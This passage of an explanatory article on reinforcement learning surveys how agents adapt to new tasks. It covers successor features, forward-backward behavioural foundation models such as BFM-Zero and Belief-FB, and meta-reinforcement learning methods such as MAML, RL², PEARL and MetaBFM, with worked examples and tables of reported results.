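Suppose the robot has learned two policies. Policy A has totals of (4, 1), so it mostly stays in the kitchen, and policy B has totals of (1, 3). The owner first wants only the kitchen cleaned, which gives weights of (1, 0). Later, someone is cooking, so the owner wants the robot out of the kitchen and in the living room, which gives weights of (−1, 2).

| | Kitchen total | Living-room total | Value with weights (1, 0) | Value with weights (−1, 2) |
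|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy A | 4 | 1 | 4 | −2 |
| Policy B | 1 | 3 | 1 | 5 |

The robot can switch from A to B without trying either policy under the new reward.

A score in the Prisoner's Dilemma has the same form, $Rc+Pd+Ta+Sb$, where the four outcome counts are the feature totals and the four payoffs are the weights. Over 100 rounds against Tit-for-Tat, always cooperating gives mutual cooperation in every round, while always defecting gives one round in which only the agent defects and 99 rounds of mutual defection. Under the default payoffs of Kejriwal and colleagues, these strategies score 600 and 109 points. Under their change 4, which sets R to 1 and P to 6, they score 100 and 604. An agent that had stored both sets of counts could switch to defecting as soon as it read the new payoffs.

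An agent can also combine its stored policies. In generalised policy improvement, it considers each action at every step, calculates the value of taking that action and then following each stored policy, and takes the action with the highest value:

$$\pi(s)=\arg\max_a\,\max_i\; w^{\top}\psi^{\pi_i}(s,a).$$

For example, a robot has one stored policy that fetches the coffee and stops, and another that fetches the post and stops. A new reward gives 2 points for the coffee and 1 for the post. Ignoring discounting, the first policy is worth 2 at the start and the second is worth 1, so the robot goes for the coffee. Once it has the coffee, the first policy is worth nothing more and the second is still worth 1, so it goes for the post. It earns 3 points, more than either policy would earn alone.

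If the stored totals are accurate, this rule never does worse than the best stored policy. But if no stored policy ever waters the plants, a reward for watering them gives every action a value of zero.

### One network for many policies

Newer methods replace the list of policies with a single network that takes a task vector $z$, a list of numbers, as input. *Fast Adaptation with Behavioral Foundation Models* (Sikchi, Tirinzoni and colleagues, 2025) describes two roles for $z$. It gives the weights of a reward, $\phi(s)^{\top}z$, and it selects the policy $\pi_z$ trained for that reward. Training covers many random values of $z$, so the network learns policies for a wide range of tasks. A behavioural foundation model is an agent of this kind, which learns without rewards but can produce approximately optimal policies for many rewards.

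When a new reward arrives, the system looks for the weights that best reproduce it across a set of stored states. This is ordinary linear regression:

$$z_r=\arg\min_z\;\mathbb{E}_{s\sim\rho}\Big[\big(r(s)-\phi(s)^{\top}z\big)^2\Big],$$

where $\rho$ is the distribution of the stored states. The agent then follows $\pi_{z_r}$.

Someone still has to choose the features. A successor measure avoids this choice by keeping a total for every state, or for every region $X$ of a continuous environment:

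$$M^{\pi}(X\mid s,a)=\Pr(s_1\in X)+\gamma\Pr(s_2\in X)+\gamma^2\Pr(s_3\in X)+\cdots,$$

where $s_1$, $s_2$ and so on are the states that the agent reaches after taking action $a$ in state $s$ and then following $\pi$.

Suppose $\gamma=0.5$ and a robot in the hall moves to the study, then to the kitchen, where it stays. The study's total is 1, and the kitchen's is $0.5 + 0.25 + 0.125 + \cdots = 1$. If each step in the kitchen is worth 3 points and each step in the study is worth −1, the policy's value is 3 − 1 = 2. The same two totals give the policy's value for any other reward.

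A table of such totals quickly becomes too large. With a million states, it would have a trillion entries for a single policy, even without counting actions. Forward-backward representations, or FB, approximate it with two networks:

$$M^{\pi_z}(s'\mid s,a)\approx F(s,a,z)^{\top}B(s')\,\rho(s').$$

The forward network $F$ summarises where policy $\pi_z$ leads from the current state and action, and the backward network $B$ describes each possible destination. Each network outputs a list of perhaps 512 numbers.

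Training relies on the consistency rule that the expected visits to a state $s'$ must equal the chance of arriving there in the next step, plus $\gamma$ times the expected visits to $s'$ from wherever the agent lands. The rule doesn't involve a reward, and recorded steps are enough to check it.

The value of an action for a new reward follows directly from the approximation:

$$Q(s,a)=\sum_{s'}M^{\pi_z}(s'\mid s,a)\,r(s')\approx F(s,a,z)^{\top}\,\mathbb{E}_{s'\sim\rho}\big[B(s')\,r(s')\big].$$

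The expectation on the right is the task vector $z_r$. The system computes it by multiplying each stored state's $B$ by that state's reward and averaging the results. If three states have $B$ values of (2, 0), (0, 2) and (1, 1), and rewards of 3, 0 and −3, the average is (1, −1). If $F$ is then (4, 1) for turning left and (1, 3) for turning right, the actions have values of 3 and −2, so the agent turns left.

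*Soft Forward-Backward Representations for Zero-shot Reinforcement Learning with General Utilities* (Bagatella, Rupf and colleagues, 2026) restates FB's theoretical guarantee for environments with finitely many states and actions. If the approximation is exact and every $\pi_z$ is the best policy for its own $z$, FB finds an optimal policy for any bounded reward. But an exact version generally needs lists about as long as the number of state-action pairs, so practical models only approximate it.

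The guarantee also covers only goals that can be written as a sum of rewards over time. Bagatella and colleagues describe an environment with one state and two actions, where the goal is to take both actions equally often. Fixed rewards for each action can't express this goal, because if one action earns more, the best policy always takes it, and if both earn the same, every policy is optimal. FB may therefore return a policy that always takes the same action. Their version of FB trains policies with varying degrees of randomness and searches among them once the goal is given.

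### What the agent receives with the new task

The system needs rewards for many states to calculate the task vector $z_r$, so the agent's first attempt still depends on data about the task. If there is a reward formula, the system can apply it to stored states. Otherwise, someone has to label states or the agent has to collect rewards itself. For example, if the organisers of a Prisoner's Dilemma secretly changed a payoff, the agent would have to play some rounds before it could calculate a new task vector.

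In *BFM-Zero* (2025), Li, Luo and colleagues specify a humanoid robot's task with a reward, a target pose or a motion to copy. For a target pose, the task vector is $B$ of that pose, and for a motion, it is the sum of $B$ over the next few poses. The researchers call the robot's behaviour zero-shot if it needs no further interaction with a simulator or the real world after training, and few-shot if it has to collect new data over a few episodes. By this definition, behaviour can be zero-shot however much information about the reward the robot is given.

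### Controlling a humanoid

A humanoid has many joints to coordinate, and most of the ways it could move look nothing like human movement and end in a fall. FB-CPR, a version of FB for simulated humanoids, therefore learns partly from motion-capture recordings of people. A second network learns to distinguish the recordings from the agent's own movements, and the agent gets a bonus when that network can't tell them apart. Researchers test the trained agent on 45 tasks defined by rewards, such as raising the arms, crawling or moving in a given direction.

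Li and colleagues adapted FB-CPR for a real robot, the Unitree G1, which has 29 controllable joints. They trained it in simulation with 40 recorded motions, each several minutes long. To prepare it for the real world, they randomised friction, the masses of the robot's body parts and other physical properties. The policy received only what the robot's sensors would provide, with a short history, while the networks that evaluated it during training received the full state of the simulation. Extra penalties discouraged movements that could damage the hardware.

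They compared this robot with an idealised version that saw everything and faced no randomised physics. The realistic version was 2.5% worse at copying motions and 10.7% worse at reaching poses, but 26% worse on tasks defined by a reward, where its average return was 222 compared with 299 for the idealised version. One likely reason is that the task vector depended on which stored states the system happened to sample. For one of the two rewards they examined closely, a few samples produced very poor behaviour.

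Performance changed by less than 7% in a different physics simulator. The robot could also copy motions and reach poses from another collection it had not trained on, although the average error for poses was a third higher. Li and colleagues caution that the two collections are hard to compare directly.

The tests on the real robot covered a few selected tasks, and success rates were not measured. Using one model with no retraining, the robot walked, danced, crouched and sat. Adding the reward for moving backwards to the reward for raising the arms made the robot do both at once. It also got up by itself after someone pulled it to the ground.

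The original task vector was not enough for a larger change in the robot's physics. When the researchers attached 4 kg to the robot's torso and asked it to stand on one leg, it lost its balance and hit something within five seconds. They searched for a better task vector by repeatedly trying a batch of vectors and drawing the next batch from near the best ones. With the new vector, the robot balanced for more than 15 seconds without any change to the network's weights.

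### Searching for a better task vector

The payload test suggests that a model can contain better policies than the one it selects. Sikchi and colleagues tested this on 64 tasks with four kinds of behavioural foundation model, including FB and FB-CPR.

An agent can make a poor selection because its features cannot express the reward. Suppose a robot is equally likely to be at position −1, 0 or 1 in a corridor, and its only feature is its position. If the right-hand end is worth 1 point and the other positions nothing, the regression gives a weight of 0.5. The reconstructed rewards are −0.5, 0 and 0.5, so the robot correctly goes right. But if only the middle is worth a point, the best weight is 0 and the reconstructed reward is zero everywhere, so the robot has no reason to prefer any position. More realistic features usually capture only part of a reward.

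One remedy, LoLA, starts with the calculated task vector and samples several others near it. Each vector controls the agent for a limited number of steps from the same starting state, and the search then moves towards the higher-scoring vectors. After only 20 episodes, average returns were about 10% higher on simpler simulated robots and about 40% higher on the humanoid. LoLA requires a simulator because it must be able to return the agent to any earlier state, which isn't possible with a physical robot.

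ReLA, the other method, doesn't need such resets. It learns a correction for the part of the reward that the features miss. On the simpler robots, its performance fell at first, but after 300 episodes it did about as well as LoLA. Both methods adjust only a task vector with a few hundred numbers. Retraining the whole control network, which has millions of parameters, quickly destroyed the humanoid's skills.

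A longer experiment helped identify the cause of the poor selections. Sikchi and colleagues searched for task vectors over 3 million training steps, using either the true reward or a reconstruction of it from the features. The true reward consistently led to better policies, so the reconstruction had lost useful information. For two of the models, even searching with the reconstructed reward and the original data improved results by 10% to 15%, which suggests that their policies weren't fully trained for their own task vectors.

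### Do the features need a complicated method?

FB learns its features by predicting which states the agent will visit far into the future. *Regularized Latent Dynamics Prediction Is a Strong Baseline for Behavioral Foundation Models* (Jajoo, Sikchi and colleagues, 2026) presents a simpler approach, RLDP. Its network turns a state into a list of features and learns to predict the features of the next few states from the agent's actions.

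A network trained only to predict its features could do so perfectly by giving every state the same features, but it could then express only a reward that was the same everywhere. In practice, the features of different states became more alike during training without becoming identical, so Jajoo and colleagues added a penalty for overlap between features. If two features are always equal, for example, then $w_1\phi_1+w_2\phi_2$ equals $(w_1+w_2)\phi_1$, and the second feature adds nothing to the rewards that the model can express.

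They compared RLDP with FB and with PSM, a method that learns features from the successor measures of a large set of policies. All three learned from recordings of an exploring agent and used 512 features. The table shows average returns over four tasks per environment, calculated from their results. The first row uses features from an untrained network.

| | Walker | Cheetah | Quadruped | Point mass | All 16 tasks |
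|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained features | 198 | 128 | 171 | 183 | 170 |
| FB | 764 | 377 | 554 | 610 | 576 |
| PSM | 712 | 434 | 546 | 629 | 580 |
| RLDP | 624 | 436 | 613 | 671 | 586 |

The three trained methods have similar average scores, which supports the claim that RLDP can match more complex methods but not that it is generally better. Their scores on individual tasks can differ widely. On a task that requires the walker to do flips, FB scored 977 and RLDP 493. On a task that requires the quadruped to jump, RLDP scored 733 and FB 567.

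On the 45 humanoid tasks, RLDP was again competitive with the other methods. On tasks such as crawling, they all did worse than a model that had also learned its features through direct interaction with the simulator.

### Narrow data and missing information

Recordings of an agent that explored widely are easier to learn from. Real recordings often show people or machines doing the same few things, so a model has to estimate the results of actions it has never seen. It may then choose an action because it overestimates how good the result would be.

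*On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* describes a test in which agents had to reach two goals after learning from recordings with every move to the left removed. FB overestimated the value of the missing moves and reached neither goal. A conservative version, which lowers the estimated value of actions absent from the data, reached both. In other tests, FB predicted higher values as the recordings became fewer and less varied, even though its policies performed badly. A high predicted return is therefore not evidence that the agent has understood a new task.

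RLDP may suffer less from this problem because it learns features only from actions in the recordings. FB learns them while estimating the results of its own policies, which may choose actions that the recordings lack. Jajoo and colleagues found that RLDP beat every method they compared it with on five of six tasks with narrower recordings.

Another approach keeps the trained model and corrects the choice of task vector. Asadulaev, Bobrin and colleagues (2026), in *Zero-Shot Off-Policy Learning*, estimate a policy's return by reweighting rewards in the stored data. If a policy would spend 20% of its time in states that make up only 5% of the data, rewards there count four times. FB already contains what is needed to estimate these weights:

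$$\frac{\text{share of the policy's time at }(s,a)}{\text{share of the data at }(s,a)}\approx(1-\gamma)\,W_z^{\top}B(s,a),$$

where $W_z$ is the average of $F$ over the agent's possible starting points. The method adjusts $z$ step by step to raise the estimated return, with penalties for extreme weights and for moving far from the original task vector. Asadulaev and colleagues report consistent improvements on humanoid and other tasks. Because the estimate ignores anything absent from the data, it can't credit a policy for reaching a valuable state that nobody recorded.

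Missing information at test time causes a different kind of failure. *On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* tested the two FB networks, $F$ and $B$, with noisy observations of a simulated walker. Noise in the inputs to $B$ led the agent to misidentify its task, because $B$ turns rewards into the task vector, while noise in the inputs to $F$ and the policy led it to misjudge its current state. The proposed remedy is to give the networks a memory of recent observations and actions.

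### Why changed dynamics confuse the model

The theory behind these methods assumes that the environment works as it did during training. If a door that used to be open is now locked, the stored predictions about where each policy leads may be wrong. *Zero-Shot Adaptation of Behavioral Foundation Models to Unseen Dynamics* (Bobrin, Zisman and colleagues, 2025) shows that training ordinary FB in many different environments does not solve this problem, because the method handles the mixture poorly.

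The forward network receives a state, an action and a task vector, but nothing that identifies the environment. If the same action leads to different places in different environments, the network can only learn an average. Suppose a door directly ahead of the agent is open in half of the training environments, and a longer, six-step route is always open. Getting through by either route earns 1 point, and the discount factor is $\gamma=0.9$.

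In the mixed data, an attempt at the door succeeds half the time. The model therefore gives each attempt an independent 50% chance of success, so the value $V$ of repeatedly trying the door satisfies $V=0.5+0.5\times0.9V$, which gives 0.91. The longer route is worth $0.9^5$, or 0.59, so the agent heads for the door. If the door is locked, it stays locked however many times the agent tries it, so the agent keeps trying forever.

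| Policy | Value predicted from mixed data | True average value |
|---|---|---|
| Keep trying the door | 0.91 | 0.50 |
| Take the longer route | 0.59 | 0.59 |
| Try the door once, then take the longer route | – | 0.77 |

The best of these policies requires the agent to remember that the door was locked, as in Ghosh and colleagues' guessing game. Ordinary FB has no memory, so the table has no prediction for that policy.

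Bobrin and colleagues found a similar failure in two environments with random wall layouts. FB did no better than an agent that moved at random, probably because its averaged policy got stuck at obstacles.

Their remedy, Belief-FB, first lets the agent move at random in the new environment for one episode, without rewards. A transformer, the type of network used in language models, then turns the recorded steps into a summary $h$ of how the environment works, which it learns to do by predicting next states in the training environments. The forward network receives $h$ along with the task vector, so it can make different predictions for different environments. The backward network is shared across environments, because giving it $h$ too made the results worse.

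An extension, Rotation-FB, also draws task vectors from near $h$ during training, whereas ordinary FB draws them from all directions. Environments that work differently therefore use different regions of task-vector space and interfere less with each other.

The experiments used 30 training layouts and 20 new ones for two navigation environments. For a simulated ant that has to walk forward, they used 16 training wind directions and 4 new ones. The table includes HILP, whose features place states further apart the longer it takes to get from one to the other, and a version of FB that receives a label for each environment.

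| Method | Four rooms, new | Point mass, trained | Point mass, new | Ant, trained | Ant, new |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FB | 0.15 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 390 | 250 |
| HILP | 0.20 | 0.45 | 0.25 | 410 | 410 |
| FB with labels | 0.10 | 0.92 | 0.08 | 780 | 50 |
| Belief-FB | 0.40 | 0.76 | 0.45 | 680 | 550 |
| Rotation-FB | 0.61 | 0.88 | 0.55 | 740 | 640 |

FB with labels did best in familiar environments and worst in new ones. Labels let the network separate its predictions for known environments, but a new label gives it no information about how the new environment behaves. A summary of the environment's behaviour can still be useful if the new environment resembles some of the old ones.

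The wind test is fairly mild, because any new direction on a circle lies between two directions from training. Bobrin and colleagues also trained an object-handling model with friction coefficients between 0.4 and 1.0, then tested it outside that range, between 0.1 and 0.3. Rotation-FB fell from 0.70 to 0.55, and ordinary FB fell from 0.40 to 0.20.

Belief-FB is zero-shot with respect to the reward but not the environment, since it needs an exploratory episode in each new environment. Recordings shorter than a full episode of 100 steps gave poor results. Bobrin and colleagues also acknowledge that random exploration could fail in more complex environments. For example, a robot that moves at random might never reach the locked door, and so would have no evidence that anything had changed. Grigsby and colleagues' proposed hybrid, MetaBFM, combines a behavioural foundation model with meta-learning.

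## How does an agent learn a new task within a few attempts?

An agent with several attempts at a new task can use the early ones to find out what the task is. Meta-reinforcement learning prepares an agent for this by training it on many tasks, with several attempts at each.

Learning happens in two loops. In the inner loop, the agent adapts to one task from its own attempts. In the outer loop, training adjusts how the agent adapts, based on its results across many tasks. Beck and colleagues imagine a robot chef that goes through the outer loop in many simulated kitchens and then needs only the inner loop in a customer's home. The outer loop takes much more data than ordinary training, so it makes most sense for an agent that must adapt often.

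### Which attempts count

Designers can score the agent on all of its first $k$ attempts, or give it $k$ free attempts and score only the next one:

$$J_{\text{total}}=\mathbb{E}_{M}\Big[\sum_{i=1}^{k}G_i\Big],\qquad J_{\text{after}}=\mathbb{E}_{M}\big[G_{k+1}\big].$$

Here $M$ is a task drawn from the training distribution and $G_i$ is the return on attempt $i$.

How much the agent should explore depends on whether its early attempts count. Suppose a delivery robot knows a route worth 5 points. A shortcut would be worth 10, but there is an 80% chance that it is blocked, and a blocked attempt earns nothing. If two attempts count, using the known route twice earns 10 points. Trying the shortcut first earns 0.2 × 20 + 0.8 × 5 = 8 on average, so the robot should use the known route. If only the second attempt counts, trying the shortcut first earns 0.2 × 10 + 0.8 × 5 = 6 points on average, compared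 with 5 for the known route, so the robot should explore.

Exploring can also raise the total score when every attempt counts, if there are enough attempts. Over $k$ scored attempts, trying the shortcut first is worth $6k-4$ points and ignoring it is worth $5k$, so trying it is better when $k$ is more than 4.

### MAML: a good starting point for learning

MAML looks for starting weights $\phi$ from which one small update, or a few, will produce a good policy for any of the training tasks. Training repeats four steps:

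1. The agent attempts several tasks with the starting weights $\phi$.
2. For each task $i$, the inner update moves the weights in the direction that raises the estimated return $J_i$ fastest: $\phi_i'=\phi+\alpha\nabla J_i(\phi)$, where $\alpha$ sets the size of the step.
3. The agent attempts each task again with its adapted weights $\phi_i'$.
4. The outer update changes the starting weights to improve these later results: $\phi\leftarrow\phi+\beta\,\nabla_{\phi}\sum_i J_i(\phi_i')$, where $\beta$ is another step size.

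After training, the agent needs only the inner update. The best starting point for learning can differ greatly from the policy that does best without learning. Suppose a policy has a single adjustable number, $\phi$. Its return is $-\phi^2$ on task A, which is best at 0, and $-2(\phi-3)^2$ on task B, which is best at 3. With $\alpha=0.25$, two possible starting points give these returns:

| Starting point | A before the update | B before the update | A after the update | B after the update |
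|---|---|---|---|---|
| $\phi=2$, the best compromise without learning | −4 | −2 | −1 | 0 |
| $\phi=0$, the best start for one update | 0 | −18 | 0 | 0 |

MAML would choose 0. That start does terribly on task B at first, but a single update takes it exactly to 3.

Real agents have to estimate the gradient from a few noisy attempts. Beck and colleagues point out that a chef learning this way might touch a hot stove several times before the estimate was good enough for it to learn not to. MAML also can't adapt during an attempt, because it changes the weights only after collecting whole episodes.

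### RL²: a memory that lasts between attempts

RL² adapts to a new task by updating the hidden state of a recurrent network rather than its weights. At every step, the network updates its hidden state using the current state, its previous action and the reward for that action. The hidden state resets only when the task changes. The outer loop uses ordinary reinforcement learning and treats the whole series of attempts as one long episode, so it trains the agent to maximise the total return across all attempts.

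An RL² agent learns how to explore through training rather than following a programmed method. If exploring early leads to higher rewards later, training makes it more likely. The agent can also react immediately to experience, so a chef with the same kind of memory could learn to avoid a stove after touching it once.

Learning to explore this way can be very slow. For example, a robot chef gets a reward for finding the ingredients only if it then cooks a meal, but it can't practise cooking until it has found them. DREAM, another method that Beck and colleagues describe, trains one policy to gather information and another to use it. The second policy can practise from the start because DREAM gives it a label identifying the task. Every training task therefore needs a label.

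The hidden state may also lose details that turn out to matter later. A transformer can access the earlier steps themselves instead, but the computation required rises steeply with the length of the history. If the model compares every step with all earlier ones, doubling the number of steps roughly quadruples the number of comparisons.

### The ideal explorer

A standard test of exploration puts the agent at the centre of a circle with a goal hidden somewhere on the edge. A simplified version has eight equally likely spots for the goal. In one move, the agent can go from the centre to any spot, go from a spot to a neighbouring one, or stay put. Each attempt starts at the centre and lasts four moves. The agent earns 1 point for every move that ends at the goal, and can detect the goal only by earning a point.

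The best strategy is to walk round the ring until a point appears, then stay there. If the agent finds nothing in four spots on its first attempt, it starts the second at the fifth spot. The average results are as follows.

| Strategy | Total over three attempts | Third attempt only |
|---|---|---|
| Go to the same spot every time | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| Pick one untried spot per attempt and stay there | 3 | 1.5 |
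| Walk round the ring until the goal appears | 8.5 | 4 |
| Know the goal from the start | 12 | 4 |

The theory behind the third row treats the agent's uncertainty as part of its situation. The agent keeps a belief $b$, which gives the probability of each possible task in view of everything it has observed. The expected reward for action $a$ in state $s$ is then

$$R^{+}(s,b,a)=\mathbb{E}_{M\sim b}\big[R_M(s,a)\big].$$

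The first move to a spot has an expected reward of 1/8. If it fails, the next has an expected reward of 1/7, because only seven spots remain. After four failures the agent returns to the centre, but its situation has changed, because each of the four untried spots now has a 1/4 probability of holding the reward.

In a Bayes-adaptive Markov decision process, each state combines the ordinary state with this belief. The best policy explores exactly as much as is worthwhile, given the number of attempts left. It can be calculated only for the simplest problems, because the agent would have to plan for every belief it might hold. RL² can approximate it in principle, since the history that the network receives contains everything needed to work out the belief.

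### VariBAD and PEARL: working out the task

Some methods train the agent to form a belief explicitly. In VariBAD, one network turns the history so far into a mean and a variance for a task vector $m$, a short list of numbers that describes the task. Other networks then use $m$ to predict the next state $s'$ and the reward $r$ for each step in the whole series of attempts $D$, including steps that the agent has yet to take. Training raises the probability that they assign to what actually happens:

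$$\sum_{(s,a,r,s')\in D}\big[\log p(s'\mid s,a,m)+\log p(r\mid s,a,m)\big].$$

Predicting rewards on the ring requires $m$ to capture where the goal is. The policy receives the mean and variance along with the current state, so it can learn to search when the variance is high and go straight to the goal when it is low.

PEARL turns each recorded step into a separate bell curve over possible values of the task vector, then multiplies the curves together. If one step gives an estimate of 1 and another gives 3, each with a variance of 1, the combined estimate is 2 with a variance of 0.5. Before each attempt, PEARL draws one task vector from the combined distribution and acts as if it were correct until the attempt ends.

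On the ring, PEARL's method amounts to the one in the second row of the table. Beck and colleagues explain that a single policy both explores and exploits, and that it always acts as if the task were known. PEARL therefore never walks round the ring, because an agent that knew where the goal was would have no need to.

### Learning from recordings of learning

In-context reinforcement learning is in-context learning in which the input contains experience of a task. RL² also fits this description and trains by live trial and error, but several of the best-known methods train on recordings instead.

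Algorithm Distillation, from 2022, trains a transformer on the learning histories of other agents. Each history records the observations, actions and rewards of an agent that improves over many attempts, and the transformer learns to predict the next action from what came before. To predict well, it has to learn how the agent's actions change in response to its results. In a new task, the transformer chooses its own actions and adds the results to its input.

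The recordings therefore have to show improvement, and the input must be long enough to include it. An expert who already knows where the goal is on the ring goes straight there every time, so recordings of experts alone would have no examples of searching or recovering from a failed guess.

The Decision Pretrained Transformer, from 2023, takes a shuffled set of steps from a task, plus one further observation, and learns to predict what an expert would do at that observation. The recorded steps can come from poor play, as long as an expert supplies the right action for each observation the model is trained to respond to.

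DeepMind's AdA, also from 2023, learned by live trial and error on a much larger scale. Grigsby and colleagues call it a rare exception in a field that mostly studies toy problems, because its developers adapted a commercial game engine to generate complex tasks. Beck and colleagues note that it also needed carefully chosen and ordered tasks, a teacher network to imitate, and a very large amount of experience. AdA received information about its series of attempts but did not use that information to change its behaviour. Since an agent should normally explore more when it has many attempts left, Beck and colleagues infer that AdA's tasks may not have required difficult exploration.

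### What recent agents achieve

Polubarov, Lyubaykin and colleagues (2026) ran the largest of the recent tests in *Vintix II*. They trained a Decision Pretrained Transformer with 928 million parameters on 709.7 million recorded steps from 209 tasks, including robot control, driving and heating buildings. They kept 46 other tasks for testing. A score of 0% matches random play and 100% matches the expert.

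With 2,500 steps of expert play in its input, the agent reached the following scores on unseen tasks in its four best domains.

| Domain | Score |
|---|---|
| MetaDrive (driving) | 102% |
| ControlGym (industrial and physical control) | 100% |
| SinerGym (heating and cooling) | 92% |
| CityLearn (energy use in buildings) | 78% |

These scores measure learning from demonstrations. In other runs, the agent started with an empty input and had to learn from its own attempts. It did about as well in eight of the ten domains, but worse in the other two, which involve robot arms or hands.

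Evidence of few-shot learning would have to come from improvement over later attempts. Equal scores with and without demonstrations don't prove that the agent learned quickly from its own attempts, because it may have had little to learn. In four domains, it was already close to the expert in the first episode on the training tasks.

Polubarov and colleagues acknowledge that their agent is still limited at exploring. One likely reason is that its training labels come from experts who already know the task, so the labels show the right action but not how to search for it. The agent also uses separate input and output networks for each group of tasks that share the same kinds of observations and actions, so it can't take on a task from an entirely new domain.

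In *METTA*, Najar, Hasani and colleagues (2026) tried a different kind of memory, a small network inside the agent that is trained at every step of an attempt. It learns to turn one version of what the agent has just experienced into another. For example, the small network could be a single number $w$ that starts at 0 and should turn an input of 1 into 2. With a step size of 0.5, the first update moves $w$ to 1 and the second moves it to 1.5. The surrounding network, whose weights stay fixed after training, controls what is stored and how it is read back.

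At the end of each attempt, METTA stores a short summary. In later attempts, it uses these summaries instead of every past step, so long histories take much less computation to process. In a maze with a reward only at the goal, it explored new areas over ten attempts and repeated fewer of its old routes.

Najar and colleagues also report a success rate of over 50% on Meta-World, a set of 50 kinds of task for a simulated robot arm, such as opening doors and pressing buttons. In the two versions of the test, the agent trained on either 10 or 45 kinds of task and was then tested on kinds that were absent from training.

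### Why meta-learning needs many rewards

A behavioural foundation model can also learn from its own attempts, using a method called OptiBFM. The model starts without the usual set of reward-labelled states and updates its estimate of the task vector from the rewards it encounters. Grigsby and colleagues used OptiBFM to compare such models directly with meta-learning.

They tested both in ColorGrid, where the agent looks for the most valuable cell in a grid. The agent sees the cells relabelled in a hidden order, so a move to a neighbouring cell looks like a jump to an unrelated part of the grid. Each cell's reward is also hidden. Each agent had six episodes of 80 steps on a 9-by-9 grid.

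The meta-learning agent, a version of RL², generalised better as it trained on more layouts or more reward functions, but it needed many of both to do as well on new tasks as on familiar ones. If it trains on few reward functions, it can learn a shortcut. For example, if it has trained on only four, it may be able to work out from the reward in one cell which of the four applies and where the best cell is. When it faces a fifth reward function, it goes to the wrong cell if it uses the same shortcut.

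The behavioural foundation model could adapt to any number of new rewards as long as the layout stayed the same, because its training had never used reward labels. It was slower and only just levelling off after six episodes. But when it trained on several layouts, it failed almost immediately because it averaged over them, as ordinary FB does.

Grigsby and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison was slightly unfair to meta-learning because both agents learned from recordings of random play. When agents gather their own experience during training, meta-learning works much better and behavioural foundation models do much worse.

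### Giving the model a sense of its environment

Grigsby and colleagues added a network that summarises the history at every step to help the model recognise its environment. The network learns by inferring which action led from one state to the next and predicting the next state's features. Because it runs at every step, it can update its summary during the first attempt, whereas Belief-FB needs an exploratory episode before it can start.

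The experiment used a simulated Unitree G1 humanoid, which had to copy recorded human movements despite random wind and changes in gravity. Lower numbers in the table are better.

| Training | Joint position error, familiar conditions | Velocity error, familiar conditions | Joint position error, new conditions | Velocity error, new conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No wind or gravity changes | 117.2 | 1.64 | 194.7 | 2.81 |
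| Wind and gravity changes | 132.7 | 1.77 | 151.6 | 2.13 |
| The same, with a summary that predicts the next state | 125.3 | 1.73 | 149.3 | 2.09 |
| The same, with a summary that predicts the next state's features | 121.5 | 1.68 | 145.9 | 2.06 |

Training in varied conditions raised the joint error in familiar conditions by 15.5, and the better summary removed 11.2 of that increase. In new conditions, varied training alone cut the error by 43.1, and the better summary cut it by only another 5.7. The four versions rank in the same order on two other measures, acceleration and overall similarity to the recorded movement.

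### A hybrid with adjustable settings

In MetaBFM, the hybrid of this improved model with meta-learning, the policy learns to choose actions with a high value of

$$(1-\alpha)\,Q_{\text{SF}}+\alpha\,Q_R.$$

$Q_{\text{SF}}$ is the value of an action according to the inferred task vector. $Q_R$ is its value according to a second network, which learns from a mixture of rewards, $(1-\beta)\,r_{\text{curiosity}}+\beta\,r_{\text{task}}$. The curiosity reward is high when the agent reaches states it hasn't visited in its current series of attempts, or when a prediction from its summary has just been poor.

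Training covers many values of $\alpha$ and $\beta$ between 0 and 1, and a user can change them at any time afterwards. When $\alpha=0$, the agent relies on the inferred task vector. When $\alpha=1$ and $\beta=0$, it explores, and when both are 1, it acts like an ordinary meta-learning agent.

Suppose going left has a $Q_{\text{SF}}$ of 5 and a curiosity value of 1, while going right has a $Q_{\text{SF}}$ of 2 and a curiosity value of 6. With $\beta=0$, the agent should go left if $\alpha$ is below 0.375 and right if it is above. A user could therefore start with a high $\alpha$ to explore during free attempts, then lower it once the score counts. In ColorGrid tests with few rewards to find, exploring first led to better results than relying on the task vector from the start.

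MetaBFM roughly matched a standard meta-learning agent on the kinds of task that both had trained on, but did better on new goals. In one test, the agent had to find a hidden goal on a circle while an unknown wind pushed it off course. Training included wind from every direction but no goals in one quarter of the circle. When the goal was in that quarter, MetaBFM using the inferred task vector did much better than the standard agent. MetaBFM trained on series of three attempts but kept improving for more than 20.

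This test also shows that the Bayes-adaptive ideal is optimal only for the distribution of tasks the agent expects. If two of the eight spots on the simplified ring never held the goal in training, a perfect learner would assign them zero probability and never search them.

In another test, a simulated two-legged walker with 10,000 different bodies was rewarded only for walking forwards. The researchers then gave it new bodies and rewarded it for walking backwards, crouching, or walking while crouching. The standard agent failed to follow the new rewards, while MetaBFM improved over many attempts by inferring the task vector. With this setting, MetaBFM was noticeably worse at ordinary walking, so the user has to know whether a task is familiar before choosing the setting. Grigsby and colleagues acknowledge that making this choice in practice may require separate tasks for tuning the settings,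 or a rule that adjusts them during use.

### When the new task is outside the family

Even a small change in the range of training tasks can disrupt adaptation. In *Curriculum in Gradient-Based Meta-Reinforcement Learning*, Mehta, Deleu and colleagues (2020) tested MAML on a point that moves towards a goal on a flat surface. In the usual version, both coordinates of the goal lie between −0.5 and 0.5 during training. All five training runs with this range succeeded, and the agents adapted reasonably well to goals somewhat outside it. Only three runs succeeded with a narrower range of −0.3 to 0.3, two with −1 to 1, and one with −2 to 2.

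The widest range included every test goal, so unfamiliar goals didn't cause the agents' difficulty there. Training on too many different tasks can leave MAML without a starting point that suits them all. However, Mehta and colleagues allowed only one update per goal, and more might have helped.

The design of the inner loop also affects whether an agent can learn a task unlike those it trained on. RL² learns how to adapt from the training tasks, and it can fail completely if a new task calls for a different way of adapting. Methods that infer the task have a similar problem if their task vector can't describe the new one. MAML's inner update is an ordinary learning algorithm, so it may still make progress with enough data, though this may take thousands of attempts. Beck and colleagues compare RL² to a chef who has never seen a stove and is unlikely to learn to use one, while a chef who learns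 by gradient updates could eventually do so.

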